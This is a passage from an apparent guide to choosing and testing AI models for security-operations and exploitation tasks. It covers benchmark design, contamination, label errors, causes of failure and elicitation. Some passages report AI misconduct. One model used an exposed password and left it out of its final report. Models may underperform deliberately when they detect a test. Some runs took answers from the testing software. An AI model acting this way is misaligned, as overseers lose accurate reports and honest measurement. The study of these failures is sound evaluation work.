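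SIABench also has 135 separate alerts, 80 false and 55 real, and the model must label each one as real or false after examining the network traffic. Of these benchmarks, this task is the closest match to the decision to close or escalate an alert. However, all the alerts come from network monitoring, whereas the company's assistant will mostly handle alerts about laptops and accounts. There are also too few real attacks for the company's purpose. The company requires the assistant to escalate 93% of attack alerts, and a system would have to identify all 55 to show with 95% confidence that it meets this level. A system that missed one might well be good enough, but 55 attacks are too few to confirm it.

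ExCyTIn-Bench (2025), the Microsoft test with simulated logs, uses questions that require a chain of searches, so it can show when a model reads each record correctly but doesn't know where to look next. The model still starts from a question someone else wrote.

Simbian, a company that sells AI tools to SOCs, left out the questions. In Chona, Kozlov and Kumar's *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026), the model gets a database of raw Windows logs and has to find the attack. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, it also gets a briefing about the threat. The logs come from recordings of 106 attack procedures. To pass, a model has to find at least half the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine.

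No model passed, but it is unclear how badly they failed. Chona and colleagues tested five models and report that the best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events. Simbian's press release, in TechIntelPro's *Simbian publishes world's first cyber defense benchmark*, covers 11 models and reports that the same model found an average of 46% of the attack evidence in each category. The two figures probably measure different things. An attack can leave thousands of lines in a log, and an analyst may need only a few of them to notice it, so a model could flag 4% of the lines and still be useful. A company shouldn't rely on either figure until it knows what Simbian counted.

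Simbian also benefits commercially if unaided models fail. Kumar is its chief executive, and the company told SecurityBrief US that it reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks with the software it builds around the models. This interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and Tsegai and colleagues also found that the surrounding system matters a great deal. The 95% and the 46% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much Simbian's software adds.

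A model's price may matter as much as its benchmark rank. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash but cost 100 times more to run. For a company with 3,000 alerts a day, that cost difference could determine which model it chooses.

DefenderBench, the benchmark with the faulty repair test, averages the results of eight tests of attack, defence and knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average when the benchmark came out, at 81.65. It scored 96.2 at recognising malicious messages but about 56 at recognising flawed code, where random guessing scores about 50, so the average doesn't describe either ability. The average also gives extra weight to recognising flawed code, because two of the eight tests appear to draw on the same collection of 27,318 functions. A company that uses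 DefenderBench should ignore the average and read only the scores for the tests that match its tasks.

### Finding and reproducing software flaws

The company with too many alerts can skip these tests because its assistant won't examine source code. Firms that want a model to check their software need them, as does anyone who wants to know how much the model would help an attacker.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, which has a median length of about 387,000 lines, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Scoring requires no human judgement, because the input must crash the unrepaired program but not the repaired one.

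In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the full CyberGym set, and GPT-5 succeeded on 22.0% of a 300-task sample when it could reason at length. These scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. More recent figures are available from several developers, including Anthropic, that now publish CyberGym results when they release a model.

The main score measures how well a model reproduces a flaw that someone has already described, which is easier than finding one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. Some evidence suggests that the score still indicates how well a model finds flaws. Wang and colleagues ran two models on 431 current projects without any descriptions. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5, which also scores higher on the benchmark, found 22. A comparison of two models doesn't prove much, but anyone choosing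 a benchmark should look for this kind of evidence that the score predicts success at the real task.

CyberGym covers mistakes in how programs handle memory, mostly in C and C++. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model would notice that a web shop lets one customer read another's orders.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested for flaws of that kind. Its five purpose-built web applications, including a shop and a bank, had 118 known flaws. The model had ordinary user accounts but couldn't see the source code. The counts below are for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four set-ups.

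| Set-up | Flaws found, out of 118 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model with a general instruction | 17 | 14% |
| The same, with a browser and professional testing tools | 36 | 31% |
| Tools and a step-by-step procedure for each type of flaw | 83 | 70% |
| A similar procedure without the extra tools, in which fixed rules confirm each finding | 68 | 58% |

The totals are sums of the paper's results for the five applications. Its abstract gives lower coverage for the first two set-ups (4–8% and 10–19%) than the results in the body of the paper. The counts are more reliable, but the mismatch is a reason for some caution about the paper's other results.

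After a model reports flaws, someone has to check each report. With the step-by-step procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of the flaws but also made 45 reports that matched no known flaw, so an engineer would have wasted about half of the checks.

The same study tested whether models can tell flawed code from sound code when they can read it. The models judged 150 short functions, about half of them flawed. Six general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the sound functions. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had the lowest rate, 15%, and caught 82% of the flawed functions. In this test, 85% of its warnings were correct.

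That figure would be much lower on real code, where flaws are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a firm's 10,000 functions are flawed. At the same error rates, Codex would correctly flag 82 functions and wrongly flag about 1,500, so only about one warning in twenty would be correct. A benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad cases can measure how often a model makes each kind of error, but its share of correct warnings won't apply where the mix is different.

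Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security needs specialised models, and their company, SuperIntel, makes two. Its defensive model wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 sound functions, compared with 11 for Codex. The confidence intervals for these rates overlap (about 5–19% and 9–25%), so the test doesn't establish that the specialised model is better on this measure. In the web tests, the biggest improvement came from giving a general-purpose model a good procedure. This is better evidence for their claim that procedure matters than for their claim that firms need a different model.

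### Puzzles

In each of Cybench's 40 puzzles, the model gets some files or a connection to a small server. The benchmark also divides the puzzles into subtasks, each with its own answer, such as which file contains the weakness. These show how far a model got on puzzles it didn't finish. Jajodia and colleagues count 171 subtasks in all. If a model usually answers the early subtasks and then stops, it understands the problem but can't carry the solution through.

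On a benchmark of 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so chance has a large effect on the total. If one model solves 30 tasks and another solves 34, their scores are 75% and 85%, but the confidence intervals overlap, at about 60–86% and 71–93%. If someone cites such a gap as proof that one model is better at hacking, the reader should ask how many times each model attempted the set.

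Puzzles also leave out two difficulties of real work. A puzzle always has a solution, so the model never has to conclude that a program has no flaws. A wrong submission usually carries no penalty, so a model that would send a security team many false reports can still get full marks. Success rates tend to fall on real software. Dahiya and colleagues cite results from CVE-Bench, where success rates on 40 real flaws in web applications were 3.5 to 6 times lower than on puzzles.

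This makes puzzles a poor guide for defenders. They are more useful for judging the risk of misuse, because a high score suggests that the model has some of the skills an attacker needs. A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, inflates scores because the model may be recalling answers it couldn't work out. Security benchmarks are especially prone to it because their answers are often public. People publish solutions to competition puzzles and fixes for flaws in open-source software, and the CyberCertBench questions come from free exam-preparation websites that also list the answers.

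Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on material from before and after its training data ends. CyberGym reports the date each flaw became public and makes this comparison for four models. Three did about equally well on old and new flaws. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older ones (133 of 1,365) and 5.6% of the newer ones (8 of 142).

The researchers conclude that contamination has little effect because none of the differences is statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-4.1. It was tested on only 142 newer flaws, so its true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. Contamination could therefore account for none of its score on the older flaws, or for more than half of it.

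Another approach is to disguise the material. Jajodia and colleagues reworded each incident's description, removed the names of companies and people, and gave the files neutral names. This makes it harder for a model to recognise an incident from its description, but the contents of the files are unchanged, so a model trained on a detailed solution might still recognise the attacker's address. The researchers therefore also tested models on incidents that appeared after the models' training data ended, which is the best protection when such incidents are available.

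Contamination can also be deliberate. SuperIntel trained its two models partly on examples it had generated from benchmark targets. This is a legitimate way to train a product, but a buyer should give little weight to its score on those targets.

### Wrong labels

A benchmark's scores are reliable only if its answer key is correct. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called PrimeVul to fix problems in earlier collections of flawed code. Those collections had many wrong labels, and copies of the same function appeared in both the training and the test material. PrimeVul has cleaner labels and no such copies, and the paper tested models on code that was newer than the code they had trained on.

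"Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?" reported results as F1, a score that combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. One leading model had an F1 of 68% on an older collection, BigVul, but 3% on PrimeVul. The older data had made the model look like a usable detector, and a firm that deployed it on that basis would have had almost no protection.

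Language models now write many answer keys, which introduces a different kind of error. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a plain-English request into the exact command for a security tool. The researchers had a model write 27,700 requests and commands from the tools' official manuals. When they inspected a first batch by hand, more than half of the commands contained misspelled or nonexistent options.

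Li and colleagues then had a language model check every command against the manual, ran the surviving commands on an isolated computer, and had people review the cases that the best model still failed. At each stage they found errors that the previous one had missed. After they also removed near-duplicates, 8,504 pairs remained. No freely downloadable model got more than 42% of the commands exactly right when it received only the request, and without the cleaning, errors in the answer key would have caused much of that failure.

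A user can check an answer key with little effort by having a senior analyst work through 50 tasks without seeing the answers, then compare hers with the key. If she disagrees with five of the key's answers and can defend her view, the key may be wrong about one time in ten, and a system that gave only correct answers would score around 90%. Requiring 95% on such a test makes no sense.

### Saturation

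A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Keppler and colleagues found that two older security quizzes, CyberMetric80 and the computer-security part of the general test MMLU, were saturated or nearly so. Cybench is probably saturated too for the strongest models, since Claude Mythos Preview solved most of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level puzzles and many of Cybench's are easier.

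Saturation matters less when testing a model against a requirement than when ranking models. If the company needs an assistant that can explain common commands, full marks on a fair test of common commands are a good result. But a saturated test no longer reveals weaknesses. The few remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, and the test can't show how the model would do on anything harder. For misuse, a saturated test shows that a model is at least this capable but doesn't show how much more it can do.

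The usual remedy is to make the test harder. Keppler and colleagues dropped every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which removed about half of the certification questions. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly, while one of the three small models dropped from 62% to 18%. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the filter removed many of the questions this model could answer. Filtering also cut the general industrial questions from 43 to 14, which is too few to support a pass or a fail.

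### Building the coverage table

The company can now compare its task list with the candidate benchmarks in a table, with tasks in the rows and benchmarks in the columns. For each cell, it checks whether the benchmark gives the model the same kind of input as the job, requires the same kind of answer, and scores that answer separately. It marks the cell "full" if all three are true and "part" if the match is reasonable but incomplete.

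Some good benchmarks won't get a column. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues) tests whether models can turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. The company's assistant won't write detection rules, so even an excellent score wouldn't affect the decision.

| Task | CyberCertBench | CyberSOCEval | ExCyTIn-Bench | SIABench | Cyber Defense Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
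| Explain a command or script | Part | Part | – | Part | – |
| Choose and write log searches | – | – | Part | Part | Part |
| Interpret search results, including empty ones | – | – | – | – | – |
| Close or escalate the alert | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Rate severity | – | – | – | – | – |
| Link alerts from the same incident | – | – | Part | – | Part |
| Write the note for the analyst | – | – | – | – | – |
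| Stay within its authority | – | – | – | – | – |

No cell is marked "full", and half of the rows are empty. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, a model has to interpret search results in three of the benchmarks, but none has a separate score for handling an empty search. The company therefore could not tell from a low total whether its assistant has this weakness.

The partly covered rows are good enough to draw up a shortlist. The company can drop models that do badly on SIABench's alerts without further work, but it still has to test the others on its own alerts before letting them close any.

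If no benchmark covers a task, the company can either write private test cases or leave the task out of the deployment. The choice depends on how hard the cases are to write and how much the company would lose by having people keep doing the task.

Staying within authority is the easiest to test. The assistant must not close alerts that involve a server or an administrator's account. This rule is mechanical, so a script can generate 500 cases with reliable labels, and an analyst can add misleading text to some of them. If the assistant makes no forbidden closures in 500 varied cases, its true failure rate on cases like these is probably below 0.6%. If it makes none in 100 cases, the company can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%.

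The company could test how the assistant handles empty searches by taking 100 alerts from known attacks and altering the logs so that the obvious search finds nothing, while other evidence of the attack remains. The assistant passes a case if it searches elsewhere or escalates the alert.

Notes have no single right answer, so the company needs people to grade them. Before anyone sees the notes, an analyst can list the critical facts of 50 past incidents. A colleague can then check each note against the list and the records. Listing the facts first makes graders less likely to pass a fluent note that omits something important.

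Severity is a good candidate to leave out of the test. The labels would have to come from the company's own past ratings, which aren't a reliable answer key if its analysts often disagree. An analyst will read every escalated alert anyway and can rate its severity in a few seconds. If the company doesn't test severity, it should delete it from the statement of purpose and remove the field from the assistant's output, so that nobody relies on an untested rating.

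Private cases also have weaknesses, and the most serious is that their labels can be wrong. If the company takes its harmless examples from alerts that analysts closed last year, some may be attacks that nobody noticed, and an assistant that spotted one would lose a mark. Planted attacks avoid part of this problem because the company knows what its hired testers did and when. The company should also have two analysts label each case independently, and discard or discuss any they disagree on.

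The cases also have to stay private. The company should check whether the model's provider may train on what customers send. If so, cases from the first test could end up in the training data and distort the results of the second. It also helps to withhold a third of the cases from the people who adjust the assistant's instructions, who will otherwise fit the instructions to the test.

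## Running the tests and finding out why the model failed

Suppose the company runs its assistant on 100 planted attacks and the assistant escalates 80. It needed to escalate 93, so it fails, but the score doesn't show what to do next. If the assistant didn't recognise some of the commands, a reference document might help. If it ran out of searches, the company could allow it more. If ten of the missed attacks left no trace in the logs, no analyst could have caught them either, and the company has to repair the test.

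Before a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model can't help attackers, the evaluator also has to rule out causes other than the model. The score measures how one model did with particular tools, limits, tasks and grading, any of which could have lowered it.

### Causes of failure and how to tell them apart

The table lists eight common causes, roughly in the order in which the company should check them.

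| Cause | How it might look | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task | The records of the attack are missing from the logs | An expert tries to solve the task with the same materials |
| Scoring error | The assistant escalates the alert in words that the scoring program doesn't recognise | A person regrades a sample without seeing the automatic scores |
| Refusal | The assistant declines to analyse a malicious script | Count refusals separately, and try harmless tasks that need the same steps |
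| Too small a budget | The assistant stops at its tenth search, halfway through | Raise the limit and see whether the score rises |
| Poor scaffold | The search tool cuts off results before the important line | Keep the model and change the tools, memory or instructions |
| Missing knowledge | The assistant doesn't know that attackers misuse a certain Windows program | Supply the fact |
| Faulty execution | The assistant picks the right log but searches the wrong date | Test that step alone, or have a person carry it out and return the result |
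| Lost track of a long plan | The assistant notes an odd login early on and never returns to it | Split the task into subtasks, each starting from a correct position |

Broken tasks are the first cause to check for because they can be mistaken for most of the others. The expert who checks whether a task is solvable must have only the information and tools the model had. An analyst who remembers the incident, or who opens a log the model couldn't search, hasn't shown that the task is solvable under those conditions. Refusals and exhausted budgets are usually visible in the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. Identifying the last four causes requires new runs. Some benchmarks, such as *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), help by including subtasks.

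The company should run the failed cases several times with the change and several times without it, because a model's outputs can vary between runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that this happens even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose the assistant catches 9 of the 20 missed attacks when rerun with a fact sheet, and 7 when rerun without it. The fact sheet may then account for only a small part of the improvement. The company should also use the change to rerun some cases that the assistant got right, since a fact sheet about a misused program may make the assistant escalate every harmless use of it.

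If supplying a fact improves the model's performance, the model may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to use it. The evaluator can find out which by asking about the fact in a new conversation. If the model answers correctly there, it had already learned the fact, and a reminder at the right step may work better than a longer reference document.

Testers should count refusals separately from other failures because refusals can make a capable model look incapable. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a suite of security tests from Meta, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave models harmless requests that sounded malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. A security team using CodeLlama-70B would have seen it fail at many tasks it might have been able to do.

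Harmless tasks are also a useful comparison when a model fails without refusing outright. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested whether attacks on web applications still worked when the requests passed through an AI agent. With three commercial agents, 38 to 40 of 44 attacks succeeded. Claude Code and Codex blocked none of the 40 attacks that were feasible in the test. The third agent, Grok Build, stopped a few, but only through execution errors, and it made similar errors on harmless tasks. Without that comparison, those failures might have been mistaken for caution. The researchers add that they can't establish the specific internal cause because there were so few failures and they couldn't see inside the models.

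A model may also underperform deliberately when it detects a test, and from outside this can look like any of the other causes.

### Meta's exploitation tests and Project Naptime

The best-known case of a misleading low score began with the same Meta suite, published in April 2024. Besides measuring refusals, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether models could exploit flaws in short programs. They generated the programs randomly so that no model could have memorised the answers, and checked that each program had a solution.

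Two groups of tests covered memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only the parts of memory it should. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the program didn't check the length of its input, and the model had to supply an input that changed a value stored elsewhere. The model got half a point for changing the value at all and a full point for changing it to the required one. In the more varied "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model had to make the program crash.

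Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, and the best got 0.05 out of 1. The best score on the other group of tests was 0.24. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in this area. They also noted that models that were better at coding scored higher, and that scores would probably rise.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) published different results on the same tests. They were part of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. They objected that Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard by making the model work in a way no human researcher does. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single answer in a fixed format. It couldn't write out its reasoning or run the program to see what its answer did.

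The Project Naptime system gave the model tools to look up parts of the source code, run small Python scripts for calculations, watch the program in a debugger as it handled an input, and submit an answer for automatic checking. The model could make up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each. The best buffer overflow score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and the best advanced memory corruption score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

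These headline figures combine the effect of the tools with the effects of extra attempts and other changes. Glazunov and Brand also published results that separate these effects, and the table below gives those for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
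| Advanced memory corruption, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, after the removal of a shortcut | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The tools clearly improved results on buffer overflows. A single attempt with Naptime did far better than 20 attempts without it, and every success without it earned only half a point.

The results from the other group of tests are less clear-cut. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.16 on a single attempt. When Glazunov and Brand added a standard program that detects memory errors, to make crashes more consistent, the score doubled to 0.32 without any new tools for the model. Part of the original failure therefore came from how the test registered a crash. Naptime's tools raised the single-attempt score by only another 0.04, to 0.36, but they helped much more over 20 attempts.

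Glazunov and Brand also found that some of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. When they removed it, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.58, which Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved. The 0.76 in their introduction is therefore too high, though they correct it later in the paper.

The tools didn't help every model. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without Naptime and 0.21 with it. This may not mean that it lacked the ability, because another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, improved greatly when its prompt changed. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, then as much as 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a flaw and exploit it, which the original prompt hadn't mentioned. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too but published no result for it.

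Naptime cast more doubt on Meta's scores than on Meta's forecast. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models had to improve substantially before they could matter to security researchers' daily work, partly because real research involves finding out where to look. But a developer who had cited the 0.05 score as proof that models couldn't exploit simple memory flaws would have been wrong at the time.

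Meta's next edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), again used small puzzles and found no breakthrough ability in Meta's own Llama 3 405B. Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that Naptime's successor found a previously unknown flaw in widely used open-source software. The team thought a conventional automated tester aimed at the same program would probably have been at least as effective. Newer benchmarks of this kind are designed for models to work over many steps. *ExploitGym*, for example, gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must then build on that input to achieve something an attacker would want, such as unauthorised access to files.

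### Scores on InterCode-CTF

Scores also varied between tests on an easier set of puzzles. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a practice website for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the first published test. Google DeepMind later tested Gemini 1.0 on a reduced set, and it solved 24 of 81. A third team used an elaborate scaffold called EnIGMA and reached 72 of 100.

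In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%) with a fairly simple scaffold. They began by reading the logs of failed runs and found several causes that had little to do with security. The model could see only the last five commands it had run and the first 500 characters of each result. It often found the hidden string but ran out of turns before submitting it. It also tried to use programs that weren't installed.

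They fixed these problems and had the model write down its reasoning before each command. They also raised the turn limit from 10 to 30, allowed five attempts per task, and added a planning step by a stronger model, o1-preview. Then they reversed one change at a time in the finished system.

| Change to the finished system | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o-mini) for everything except planning | 71 |
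| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No extra programs installed | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Planning by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |

Changing how the scaffold read the model's commands led to eight more tasks being solved, almost as large a difference as changing the model made. Before the change, a model that wrote a sensible command in slightly the wrong format scored zero, the same as a model whose commands made no sense.

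The 95% isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores. Turtayev and colleagues used newer models than the first two teams, and they left out 15 tasks that needed vision or unavailable websites, or that no longer matched their answers. If EnIGMA's 28 failures included all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, so the gap between the two systems could be as small as nine tasks. Contamination may also have raised the score. When the researchers asked the model to submit answers without working on the tasks, it got nine right. They thought that some of these were easy to guess but that the training data probably included part of the benchmark. The system solved at least 72 of the other 76 tasks, but some of those solutions may also have been in the training data, so the test can't show exactly how much of the score came from skill.

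Turtayev and colleagues declared the benchmark saturated and recommended harder ones, but it is still useful for testing weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models that an organisation can run on its own machines.

### Finding the right flaw and failing to use it

Poor tools don't explain every failure. Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* describes tests run in 2026 on web applications with planted flaws. He discarded six of the 60 targets because they were broken. He tested Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.8 and four openly available models, without giving them source code or hints. Kimi K3, the strongest of those four, solved 45 of the 54 remaining targets.

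He then read 54 failed runs by hand (the number of targets is also 54, by coincidence). In 46 of them, the model attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish, and it failed to find the flaw in only one. One model named the flaw and the correct technique three times in 40 turns but did something else each time. Another read the right server name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. A third worked out the whole attack but failed because of one badly formatted character.

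If this pattern holds generally, teaching models more about security won't fix most of their failures on such tasks. A tool that catches formatting mistakes, or a reminder of what the model has already concluded, might help more.

There are reasons to be careful with the 46. Koyalwar sorted the failures himself, apparently with no second reader, and he works for ProjectDiscovery, a company that makes security tools. He could read the full reasoning of the open models but only summaries for the closed ones, so he had less evidence for diagnosing the failures of Anthropic's models. He also says he can't yet tell whether a model was unable to carry out the step or just failed in that run. Two methods he tried for distinguishing these cases gave answers that differed about fivefold. An evaluator could make progress by restarting each failed run from the point where the model had identified the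 flaw, and repeating it many times with a larger budget.

About half of the successes did not follow the route the puzzle's designer intended. Some of these showed real skill, because the model had found a different flaw that worked, but others showed none. Six targets revealed the hidden string without any attack, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase. In several runs, the model took the string from the testing software instead of the target.

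In one run, the model had begun to exploit the intended flaw when it found an exposed password and used that instead. Its final report described a normal success and didn't mention the password. The run counted as a solved task, which might be acceptable for measuring attacking skill. But the omission is a serious failure for a firm that wants a model to test its own website, because the firm would fix the flaw described in the report and leave the password exposed.

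Koyalwar left Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of his tests because their safeguards blocked the work, even after he went through a verification process for security researchers. If he had scored each refusal as a failed attack, two of the most capable models available would have come last.

### Failures that belong to the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automatic tests that it can't see check whether the change is correct. Security benchmarks that ask models to repair code often score them in a similar way, though SWE-bench Verified isn't itself a security benchmark.

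OpenAI had already checked the benchmark unusually carefully in 2024, when it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs.

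They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct repairs. In 18.8%, the tests checked for changes beyond those described. For instance, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous defects.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. It comes to about 82 broken problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%.

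Some models also passed problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes, which it must have seen in training. The benchmark was therefore rewarding memory as well as marking down correct work.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so checking a test once, even with experts, evidently isn't enough.

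As a system improves, defective tasks make up a growing share of its failures. Suppose 5 of the company's 100 cases are unsolvable. An assistant that solves half of the other 95 will fail about 48 of them plus the 5 unsolvable ones, so roughly one failure in ten comes from a defective case. A better assistant that solves 95% of the solvable cases will fail about 5 of them plus the same 5 unsolvable ones, so about half of its failures come from defective cases.

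The company has good reason to examine every failure once there are few of them. But if it examines only failures, it will remove test cases that unfairly lowered the assistant's score and keep those that unfairly raised it, so the score will drift upwards. It should give reviewers a mixture of failures and successes, without saying which are which, and have them look for defects in both.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

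All these checks involve changing the test after seeing the results. This is fine for diagnosis, but it makes it easy to keep adjusting the test until the score looks right. The company should therefore write down the terms of the final run before starting it. The values in the table are only examples.

| Item | Fix before the run | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grading rule | An attack counts as caught only if the assistant escalates it within ten minutes | How often a person regrading a sample agreed |
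| Attempts | One per alert, in three separate full runs | The results of all three runs |
| Budget | 30 searches and 20 cents per alert | How many alerts hit the limit |
| Model version | The exact version, the provider and the settings | Any change during the test |
| Tools | The log search that analysts use, with no internet access | Any tool errors or outages |
| Reworded inputs | Three versions of 30 alerts, with different names, times and phrasing | How many decisions changed between versions |
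| Refusals | They count as failures, since an analyst would have to step in | Their number, separately from other failures |

The number of attempts allowed, and how many must succeed, can greatly change a test result. If a system succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time, but all five will succeed only about 0.2% of the time. The 83% figure may matter to an attacker who can check whether an attempt worked. The company's assistant can't check this when it closes an alert, so it should get one attempt in the test.

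Recording the model's name isn't enough either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says different providers may serve the same model with different abilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in or by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. It advises evaluators to run a few cases first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large difference suggests something is wrong with the set-up. The network also advises evaluators to keep full transcripts and record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded.

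The network also suggests looking closely at 2 to 5 cases, tuning the system on 70–80% of the rest, and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and they wouldn't suit the company's test of empty searches. If the company kept only 25 of its 100 cases for the final test and the assistant made no mistakes on them, the assistant's true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. The company would do better to write extra cases for tuning and save all 100 for the final test.

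Official guidance on these matters is still new. NIST took comments on its January draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. Following the draft is voluntary, and NIST says that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliably AI agents behave. The international network's advice, published in July, builds on the draft and refers readers to it for details. It leaves the special problems of testing agents, such as designing a scaffold, to other documents, so it only partly covers the company's assistant, which runs its own searches.

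*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. A small company may not need anything so formal. A dated page that describes the plan and has been read by a colleague outside the project would prevent most of the temptation to change the criteria after seeing the results.

### How much elicitation is enough

Naptime and InterCode-CTF both show large gains from elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. How much elicitation a test should use depends on the claim its score has to support, so the maximum isn't always right.

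A deployer should test the configuration it will ship, with the same model version, instructions, tools, budget and safeguards. If five attempts per alert would raise the score but cost too much in daily use, the five-attempt score is irrelevant. Elicitation still matters during development, because a deployer may reject a suitable model after trying one bad set of instructions. Once the deployer has found a configuration it can afford, it should freeze that configuration for the final test.

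Comparing models for a shortlist is harder because identical instructions may suit one model and handicap another. Tuning the instructions separately for each model avoids this, but the result then depends partly on how much effort went into each. Giving every candidate the same amount of tuning time is a reasonable compromise for a deployer, whose engineers have limited time anyway.

A misuse assessment has to measure the best performance a model can reach, because attackers won't keep to the evaluator's settings. However, no evaluator can show that they have reached it. Glazunov and Brand raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original memory corruption tests from 0.60 to 0.76 by doubling the number of steps, and they said they hadn't searched thoroughly for the best settings. Turtayev and colleagues' score rose steadily over weeks of work. An evaluator who stops while the score is still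 rising has found only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Someone could object that this standard is impossible to meet and unrealistic. A team of experts with months to spare may build a scaffold that ordinary criminals never would, but this matters less than it seems, because once one person builds and publishes a good scaffold, everyone else can use it. Turtayev and colleagues used only well-known methods and put their code online. A system tuned heavily to one benchmark may also do no better anywhere else, which is a good reason to use separate cases for the final score, in misuse tests as much as in any other.

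Evaluators can still choose a sensible stopping point. They should match at least the time, money and skill of the most capable attacker the assessment is meant to cover, use the best scaffolds already published, and continue until a larger budget no longer raises the score. They should report how much effort they put in and how the score changed with the budget. A low score from a team that spent three months building its own tools deserves much more confidence than the same score from a team that spent two days with the default ones.

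## Judging what a failure anecdote proves

People often learn about a model's weaknesses from failure anecdotes rather than tests. A failure anecdote is a report of one or a few failures that nobody selected by a stated rule. For example, someone posts a screenshot of a model calling a well-known password-stealing program harmless, or an analyst tells colleagues about the day the assistant confused two servers. At the company with too many alerts, managers could cancel the project because of a striking screenshot, or they might ignore the screenshot because the assistant passed its tests. Which reaction makes sense depends on what they think the anecdote proves.

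### What a single case can refute

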